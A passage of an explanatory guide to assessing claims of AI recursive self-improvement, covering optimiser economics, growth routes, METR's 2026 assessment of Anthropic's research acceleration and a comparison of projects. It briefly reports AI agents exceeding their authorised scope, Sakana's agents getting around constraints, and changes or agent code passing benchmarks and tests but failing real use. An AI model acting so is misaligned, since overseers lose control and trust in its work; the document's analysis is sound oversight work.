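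Suppose a customer spends $100 million a year on computing and the code optimiser saves 10% of it. The optimiser's seller could charge a quarter of the saving, or $2.5 million, and spend the profit on research. But if a rival offers an 8% saving for almost nothing, the customer will pay at most $2 million, the value of the extra saving. Revenue depends on the lead over rivals, so an industry can improve very fast while each company has little to reinvest.

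This step conflicts with UberTool's plan to keep its best tools private. Selling the optimiser would show rivals what is possible and give them a product to study, but keeping it secret would mean giving up the money and experience that customers would bring. The company could compromise by selling a service without revealing the source code. Yudkowsky thought this preserved only a small advantage on top of the progress a company gets from everyone else.

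Customers also provide data. If their contracts allow it, the company can improve the optimiser by learning from the new kinds of slow code in their programs and from the errors they find that the tests missed. Revenue helps research only if money can buy the missing input in time. If all of next year's chips are already sold, extra revenue does little for next year's experiments.

### Choosing what to improve next

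So far, people have chosen all of the optimiser's targets, and a good choice can matter more than a clever improvement. If the optimiser halves the computation in a routine that uses 2% of its computing power, it saves 1% of the total. A 5% reduction in a routine that uses 60% saves 3%, although the halving would look more impressive in a report.

A program can already make that kind of choice, because it can measure computing time directly. Choosing between making code faster and moving into chip design is much harder, because the results take years and the company can't try the other option from the same starting point.

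Tan and colleagues' system makes choices between these extremes. It decides whether to edit its scaffold, write training data or train the model next. When it could also revise its rule for deciding, it missed 8.2% of the attainable gain, compared with 16.5% when it could not. People had fixed the benchmark in both cases, so the system could choose how to reach the goal but couldn't change it. A system like this would save its staff some planning, but it wouldn't decide to enter a new industry.

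### From circuits to factories

The optimiser can start on chip design entirely in software, since a circuit design is much like a program and simulators can test it. In production, a bad instruction to a machine can ruin a batch of material or the machine itself, whereas a bad program wastes only a little computing time. Tan and colleagues say that their approach fails in production because physical actions can't always be undone and each trial may take days.

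Tan and colleagues suggest moving from simulation to a simple bench test and only then to the real instrument, with a person approving anything irreversible. This also makes the choice of target more important, because a laboratory that can run only fifty experiments a month must choose which fifty, and a list of 5,000 proposals is little help. They expect loops in automated laboratories before loops in robots that work in open surroundings, because a laboratory instrument can carry out a step and measure the result. They cite an AI agent that operated an X-ray instrument and a materials robot and turned what it learned into routines the equipment could run without it, though people still confirmed that each was safe. Their own experiments all ran on computers, so the order they expect is a forecast.

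A project that tries to bootstrap its own capabilities is likely to stall on the inputs it can't make itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a factory makes 99% of its own parts but has to buy its chips. However fast it makes the other parts, it can double its output only if it can buy twice as many chips. An assessor should therefore ask which inputs a project still buys, and whether its own work makes any of them cheaper or more plentiful.

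### Software, chips or revenue

A project can try to grow through software alone, through better chip designs, through more chip production or through revenue. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, which gives a rough way to compare these paths. They rounded down from about 11-fold, the product of yearly increases of 1.5-fold in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold in hardware investment and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. The table shows what would happen if a loop doubled the pace of one factor, so that it made two years' usual growth in one.

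| Route | Growth in its own factor | Total yearly growth | Delay in each round | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 3-fold to 9-fold | 34-fold | Minutes to months | Computing power for experiments |
| Chip design | 1.5-fold to 2.25-fold | 17-fold | Months of design, then manufacture | Factories |
| Chip production | 1.5-fold to 2.25-fold | 17-fold | Years | Equipment, materials, power and permits |
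| Revenue | 2.5-fold to 6.25-fold | 28-fold | Months to years | Customers, investors and chips to buy |

Chip design and chip production share a factor, so together they would have to double it to reach 17-fold. More production also lets companies spend money they otherwise couldn't, which the table leaves out.

Software ranks first on these figures, with the largest effect and the shortest delay. Most of the work can also happen inside one company, which makes software the route most like UberTool's. But the table presents the factors as independent, and Cunningham and colleagues note that past software progress depended partly on growing computing power.

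Better chip designs can be used sooner than new production capacity because they get more computing out of existing factories, but they don't add factories. Expanding production is the slowest route, but it removes a limit that the other routes run into. It also involves the most companies, so its gains are the hardest for one project to keep to itself. Hanson's picture of shared growth fits production best, and Yudkowsky's picture of a local runaway fits software best.

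A project that is short of chips may still have a feedback loop. In Burtsev's model, physical limits can hold down the capability that a laboratory deploys without changing whether its research gains build on one another. The laboratory might serve few customers while its internal research speeds up.

Growth on any one route will probably level off in an S-shaped curve, as Genewein and colleagues note of finite systems in general, but another route may restart it. If a software loop slowed down for lack of experiments, a new generation of chips could speed it up again.

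### Whether a tool needs aims of its own

A tool carries out the task someone gives it and then stops, while an agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses the intermediate tasks itself. The code optimiser could expand into many domains as a tool, with its company choosing each new one. People disagree about how far such a system could expand without aims of its own.

The argument that a tool needs goals of its own to extend its power is that somebody has to connect one step to the next. For example, somebody has to notice that a saving on computing could pay for a move into chip design, and then arrange the money, data and access. A system with a goal would have a reason to do this itself, because more computing power helps with almost any goal, and it could look for openings day and night. Yudkowsky remarked in the UberTool discussion that competitors who somehow don't want a superior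 position will probably not achieve one.

On the other view, users extend a tool to new domains because they benefit from doing so. Users took spreadsheets from accounting to laboratories and football clubs, though spreadsheets have no goals of their own. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. As the price falls, more people find it worth trying the tool in their own field. Hanson compared AI developers to people who raise horses because others will pay for them. The design proposed by Tan and colleagues also lets a person take any of the controlling roles, including choosing what to improve next, while the rest of the loop runs as before.

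The second view explains well how a tool spreads, but bootstrapping also requires the tool to improve. A haulage firm that uses the optimiser to plan its routes has no reason to improve it, but the company that sells it does, because a better optimiser earns more. The seller's wish for profit can therefore replace an aim in the software, though progress is slower because people must agree on a plan and sign contracts for each new domain. The software's own aims would matter most for speed, and for expansions that nobody would pay for or approve.

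A single instruction can also remove the distinction. If the company gives the optimiser a budget and tells it to keep finding ways to raise profits, the optimiser becomes an agent with an aim that people supplied. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on several occasions in 2026, so an assessor can't assume that an agent will stay within the domains its owners chose. For each domain that a project has entered, the assessor should find out who proposed the move, who approved it and who provided the money and access. If people did all of this, the next expansion will probably take about as long as the last one. If the system had already begun work before anyone approved it, the assessor can't use the earlier pace to predict the next expansion.

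## Check a claim that the loop is already running

In November 2026 an outside group reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed probably came from the company's own AI. An assessor of such a claim has to check what was measured. A company can show that AI does a lot of its research work, or that its models are improving quickly, without showing that the AI's work caused the improvement.

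### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

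METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of merged code, spending on agents, and internal surveys. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never tried the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, on tasks with a clear specification, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

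The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. METR says readers must now rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

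Readers can see METR's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. The conclusions still deserve weight because METR controlled both them and its methods. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, adds that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their expectations into unclear data.

### How steeply the scores rise

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

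The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on the analyst's assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are.

| Choice of data or method | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in Anthropic's own earlier calculation | 1.7 |
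| Anthropic's models, with newer unreleased ones added | 1.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models, allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The first figure comes from the technical document for a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2's training run ended in July, Model 3's in August or September, and Model 4's in September or October.

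Critics who look only at released models see much less acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from public data for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate. Anthropic's own calculation in the spring gave this view some support. It put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line, but the later and weaker Claude Opus 4.7 only about 1 point above it, within the margin of error. The unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but no outsider can test them.

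The philosopher Toby Ord attributes the jump to the size of the training run behind Mythos. A much larger run usually brings a one-off gain, and once he allows for it, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk in its podcast, calls this the strongest objection it has seen. It also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the published scores. If he is right, outsiders can't settle the disagreement from the public evidence.

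The figure for all developers raises a different doubt. If Anthropic had fallen behind, some of its acceleration came from catching up, which is often easier than making new advances. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it against public data, but says the test convinced him.

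A clear rise in the rate of progress isn't enough to identify its cause, because people can speed up the trend by inventing a better kind of model, whether or not AI helps them. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of four public measures had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. The cause seems to have been reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

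The index also consists of tasks that are easy to mark, which METR says may inflate its estimate of the acceleration. METR also sees reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which could have the same effect. But it also says that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, growth in scores has not sped up much, while AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

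### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could explain it only if compute had started growing at a faster rate. Suppose a company triples its training compute each year, which adds 7 points a year to its score, and better methods add another 7. If compute keeps tripling, it keeps adding about 7 points a year, so it can't explain why the score starts rising by more than 14.

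The same example shows why the change in research could be larger than the headline figure. To raise the total from 14 points a year to 26.6 (1.9 times as much), better methods would have to add 19.6 points instead of 7 (2.8 times as much). Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real split between better methods and other sources of progress.

METR's finding about compute does not rule out Ord's objection, because companies use compute unevenly. Compute can grow steadily over several years while one very large training run just after October 2025 makes the trend in the following months look steeper. Whether this happened should gradually become clear as companies release more models after Mythos.

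With compute set aside, the remaining explanations include hiring, new data, a research breakthrough and AI itself. METR estimates that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace is now exactly twice the old one, it would be 1.2 times the old one without AI, so AI would be making progress 1.67 times as fast. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, the same 80% means that AI adds less than a quarter to the pace.

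The timing only partly fits this explanation. 80,000 Hours notes that the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI came to dominate later. If so, AI's contribution grew about as fast as the other causes faded. That is possible, since a burst of hiring or a new source of data can start an acceleration that better tools then sustain. A single trend line through the whole year can't show whether the causes changed in this way, though, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might.

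Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said the company had found "very promising directions" only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Both researchers could be right about their own teams.

### Counting the code that AI writes

The rest of the public evidence for AI's role is like the figures companies publish about themselves. The most common of these figures is the share of code AI writes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Its August risk report described the share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

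This share measures who wrote the lines, not how much faster the work goes. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and an agent adds 400 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 80% but the programmers are no faster. Counting only merged code helps, because a person or a program has accepted it into the company's software, though the standard for acceptance can be lax. In a small experiment with early-2025 technology, METR found that an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

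The total amount of code is more useful than the share. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own views, estimated what this implies for research, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In all of the several standard economic models he applied, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him.

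In one such model, research output is proportional to C^a, where C is the amount of code and a is the weight of coding in research, and all other work stays the same. The result depends on the value assumed for a. Eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research if a is one half, but 1.7 times if a is one quarter.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note considers a stricter case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half of a researcher's time, making it instant would only double the number of projects finished and the amount of code written. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that each project uses four times as much as before, some of it probably wasted. An assessor can check for waste by finding out how much of the new code is still in use three months later.

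### Asking staff how much faster they work

Staff estimates cover more than code, but people judge their own speed badly. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still worth remembering.

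The wording of the question also matters. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median gain was 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work but 3 times in speed. Someone who writes a report in a third of the time may spend the time saved on work of little value. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

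Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for individual employees is not the same as a speedup for the company.

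A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. By Amdahl's law, if staff do 55% of the work 12 times faster and the other 45% at the old speed, the whole job goes about twice as fast. An assessor should therefore ask what the polls leave out, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a better way to ask how much AI raises productivity. It takes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It considers a gain that large very unlikely. A manager who has to imagine giving up the tools will probably answer more carefully than one who answers by clicking an emoji.

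Trials would be better than any survey, but they have become harder to run. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, paying them $50 an hour and randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that the wide use of AI has since made productivity on single tasks harder to measure. A likely problem with any such trial is that developers can leave out tasks they dread doing by hand, which removes the tasks where AI helps most.

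### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic reports that the share of its model research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This figure comes closer to measuring whether the loop is closed than a count of code does, because it covers whole tasks.

The share of tasks that AI leads can rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. If people lead 100 tasks a month, and staff then give Claude 35 extra ones that were never worth a person's time, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but people still lead the original 100. Something like this happens at Anthropic, where a researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. The extra experiments may well be useful.

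A share of tasks also gives a minor bug fix the same weight as a new training method, unless someone weights the tasks by importance. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so an assessor would want to see how often independent researchers rate the same tasks differently. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the rising share and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that later tasks are no harder to hand over than early ones, but a laboratory will usually hand over the easiest tasks first.

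OpenAI made a similar claim in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction in eight hours can still save most of a working day, but success rates are weak evidence that the loop runs without people unless the company also publishes how often they stepped in.

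In his summary of METR's findings, McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. So Anthropic looks like a case of bootstrapping with people in the loop, and has not reached RSI in the sense of AI doing most of the work.

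### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR is better known for its time horizon, a measure that anyone can follow from outside. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from early-2026 data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the newer rate the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, down from every 7.6 months.

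A model with a long time horizon may still be unreliable on tasks of that length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80% success. If a project needs four tasks in a row and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, it will complete all four without help in only one of 16 attempts on average.

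The measurements have also become less precise for the most capable models. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its limit was. In May, METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this test can't confirm even an impressive increase, such as from 12 hours to 24.

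Even a precise time horizon measures what a model can do, not how it was developed. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to companies spending a rising share of their compute on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is already large. A company could shift its compute budget this way without AI doing any of its research.

### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

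Anthropic's policy defines dramatic acceleration in advance, which makes the company's own claims easier to check. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

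Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report, which covers models up to 15 July, that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version that was more hesitant. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

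"Less than 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader would imagine a number further below 2, and the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

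METR had also criticised the previous risk report, in which Anthropic argued in February that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's case for it inadequate. The staff survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it, and METR now thinks this has happened.

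Anthropic's position changed within weeks. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, thought Anthropic already had. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

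Anthropic has reason to overstate its progress, because rapid progress appeals to investors. It also has reason to understate it, because crossing the threshold commits the company to serious and presumably expensive steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor its own AI development. An assessor therefore can't simply assume that its figures are too high or too low, and should compare what it tells investors with what it tells safety reviewers about the same month.

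### Whether faster progress will feed on itself

A better tool for every researcher can double a laboratory's pace once, but the pace then stays at the new level unless the resulting models speed up research further. METR's figures compare the average pace in two periods, so they can't show whether the pace is still rising. METR does mention evidence that some growth rates have increased further in recent months.

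Suppose Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace in October 2026. The table shows how much progress each of three possible futures would bring, measured in months of work at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halves every year | 10 | 17 | 22 |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| It doubles every year | 14 | 35 | 63 |

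After six months, the three futures differ by less than the error in METR's estimate. They are much easier to tell apart after a year, and the difference should be obvious after 18 months. An assessor can therefore write down a forecast for each future now and compare it with the scores Anthropic reports later. For an unreleased model, the date to use is when most employees could start using it, because that is when it can begin to speed up research.

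Some forecasters already expect the bottom row, or something faster. 80,000 Hours describes a sequence in which two years of progress takes one year, then six months, then three. This assumes that each doubling in pace makes the next at least as easy, which nobody has measured. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, says he was seriously wrong and now leans towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build it within the next year at about one in three. These changes of mind show that METR's findings surprised well-informed people, but they add no new measurements.

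METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It changed its view several times as it got more information and is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. If METR is right, none of these limits will stop a loop from speeding up, but that doesn't show the loop is strong enough to do so. The list also leaves out human review and deliberate pauses, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress while METR was still working.

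A better test would measure how much each new model speeds up the search for the next improvement. After finishing a model, Anthropic could give it to a random half of its research teams for two months while the others keep the old one, then count the improvements from each group that still work in larger training runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes a similar comparison, a run in which the original agent wrote every change.

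One trial of this kind would show how much AI helps, and a series of them would show whether the help is growing. Suppose teams with the new model find 20% more improvements than teams without it, and the next two models bring further gains of 30% and 40%. If improvements get 10% harder to find with each model, AI's help is growing faster than the difficulty, and the pace should keep rising. If the gains are instead 20%, 10% and 5%, the loop is weakening, even though the company is still faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining progress depends on numbers like these, which they could only guess.

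The trial would be expensive, because half the teams would work for two months without the best tool. Staff might also share results between groups, and the trial would miss research whose value takes longer than two months to appear. To cover open-ended work, Anthropic could repeat the shadow evaluation with every new model and check whether the original researchers still reject the papers. It could publish the results of both tests as percentages without revealing which training methods produced the gains, so its reason for the redactions would not apply.

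## Compare the projects of 2026

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, as The Indian Express notes. For every other project, an assessor has to rely on the developer's own statements, published papers and a few news reports. That evidence is uneven but enough to compare five kinds of project on the tests described so far.

| Kind of project | Loop | Feedback signal | Evidence on returns | Likely bottleneck | Reach into other domains |
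|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | Models help staff build the next models | Tests, training results and staff judgement | Good at Anthropic, thinner elsewhere | Research judgement, computing power, review | Wide, because the product is a general model |
| Companies founded to pursue RSI | AI proposes and tests changes to AI systems | Mostly benchmarks, where known | Gains in scaffolds and single training methods | Computing power and other companies' models | Wide in their plans, largely untested |
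| Program-search teams | Models write programs, some of which speed up training | Automatic scoring | Small gains per round | People have to set up each problem | Any task a program can score |
| AI chip design | AI designs chips that train later AI | Simulation, then the finished chip | No public measure of a speed-up from round to round | Manufacturing | Indirect, through cheaper computing |
| Academic and open-source work | Agents edit their scaffolds or train on their own problems | Proof checkers, tests, model judges | Well documented, but gains often fade | Computing power and access to strong models | Anyone can try the method elsewhere |

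The frontier laboratories do best overall because their product is also their main research tool. A better general model can help with code, experiments and data analysis as soon as staff start using it. The other four kinds of project are each weaker in some respect. AlphaEvolve, for example, gets excellent feedback and has sped up Gemini's training, but people must choose each problem and install the result. Academic groups have run the most informative experiments, such as comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine with a version whose improver was frozen, but they used models that other organisations trained.

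Some projects belong in several rows. Google DeepMind, for example, is a frontier laboratory with a program-search team, and its parent company designs AI chips. Progress in any of these areas can help the others, so judging each row separately underestimates the combination.

### What the frontier laboratories have shown

Anthropic has the best evidence of faster progress, because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI caused most of the increase. OpenAI has published more detail about which parts of research its agents can do. An autumn update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

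The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve finished models. If an improvement needed one task of each type, and success at one didn't affect the chance of success at the others, an agent would complete all three without help about 7% of the time. Real tasks aren't independent, but the calculation shows why people remain central to OpenAI's research even though agents do some of it very well.

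OpenAI also asked its researchers, in two separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. Like the question Redwood Research proposed, these questions make people weigh the agents against something else they need.

The answers imply a smaller gain than they seem to. Suppose research output depends two thirds on computing power and one third on staff, which is close to the split in OpenAI's spending, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. Losing 30% of its computing power would then cut a team's output by 21%, so agents that just make up for that loss raise output by about 27%. The answer about staff implies a gain of about 19%, and both gains are well short of a doubling. The researchers were guessing,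 though, and they may have thought that a team could put off some work for three months.

Google has published much less about how AI affects its pace. In *2027*, a personal newsletter, The Random Archivist quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It also reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected it to speed them up further over the next year. Neither man gave a figure in these remarks. In Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, says the company is also exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training. That could greatly shorten the loop delay, because improvements wouldn't have to wait for the next training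 run, but Hassabis also says the real world is much messier than the board games AlphaZero learned.

Other large American developers have offered even less evidence to judge. CityNews lists xAI and Microsoft among the companies that want AI to do more of its own development under supervision. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. He called the improvement slow but undeniable, but an assessor can't estimate returns from that description.

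Chinese developers are trying to close the gap, as South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) reported in June. Srugim's *חוקרים טוענים* (2026), an article on an Israeli news site, reports one of the few specific results. It says Alibaba showed its Qwen3.8-Max model working on a software project for more than 16 days without a break. The model built tools for itself, then used them to build the product. An agent that can do this might also be useful in model development, but this project was ordinary software. To demonstrate bootstrapping, Alibaba would need to show that Qwen's tools helped produce a better Qwen model.

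The laboratories' models also work across the widest range of fields. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If the result stands, it is strong evidence that a general model can work far outside AI research. But mathematics has the most reliable feedback of any domain, so success there is weak evidence of ability in law or business.

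### Sakana AI's four phases

Sakana AI is betting that a self-improving system can succeed with much less computing power than the frontier laboratories use. Former Google researchers founded the Tokyo company in 2023, and it has since set up the RSI Lab. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes the lab's four-phase plan. Most of the phases are still in the future.

| Phase | What Sakana plans | What it has so far |
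|---|---|---|
| Agent-native models | Build models for open-ended agent work from the start, along with simulated worlds | None among the results it lists |
| The AI Scientist | Have these models do whole research projects | A system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers |
| Recursive self-improvement | Have agents write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models | Agents that rewrite their scaffolds, and separate discoveries about training |
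| Democratized AI | Let countries and institutions build advanced AI with modest computing power | None |

The plan becomes a loop when the second phase feeds the first, so that better models run a better AI Scientist, which builds better models. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* reports that Sakana published the AI Scientist work in *Nature* in March 2026 and that a later version wrote a paper that passed peer review. A published paper shows that the system can carry out the steps of a research project, but to complete the loop it would have to find something that made the next model a better researcher.

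Two of Sakana's other systems come closer to this. In 2024, LLM-Squared used a language model to invent methods for training language models, including DiscoPOP, a rule for training a model on people's preferences. In 2025, ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system, found a better way to spread work across the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Both discoveries improve how people can train models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't do. But Sakana AI doesn't describe a model trained with either discovery finding the next one.

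The company's main claim is that its methods need few attempts. ShinkaEvolve solved difficult optimisation problems by trying only 150 candidate programs. That is impressive, but the number of attempts leaves out the cost of each one and the cost of training the language model that writes the programs. A system that makes 150 attempts at $10 each spends $1,500, while one that makes 10,000 attempts at 10 cents each spends $1,000.

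Sakana gives conflicting explanations for another result, its ALE-Agent's first place in a programming contest with 804 human participants. In the announcement's list of results, Sakana credits "massive inference-time scaling", which means using a great deal of computing power while the agent works. Further down, it says that the agent won by learning from its failures and "not by burning more inference". Both may have helped. Sakana could clarify how much each contributed by publishing the agent's total computing cost and its score with the learning mechanism switched off.

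Sakana is more open about what goes wrong. It says two years of work have produced loops that drifted away from useful solutions, changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints. It also promises to publish negative results. If it does, outsiders will be able to judge the RSI Lab's progress better than that of most of its competitors.

### Newer companies and their plans

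The founders of Recursive Superintelligence want an AI that sets its own research questions, answers them and learns from each round, as evolution builds on earlier innovations. They have disclosed little about how they will do this. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that the company raised more than $650 million within a few months. Its co-founders include Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Richard Socher, who has started several AI companies.

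In July 2026, Clune put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, a fairly cautious forecast for someone with a company to promote. If it hasn't arrived after two years, those figures imply a 44% chance over the following three. So he expects most of the important progress to come after mid-2028, and a lack of results before then would not count heavily against him. An assessor should therefore ask the company for a nearer milestone.

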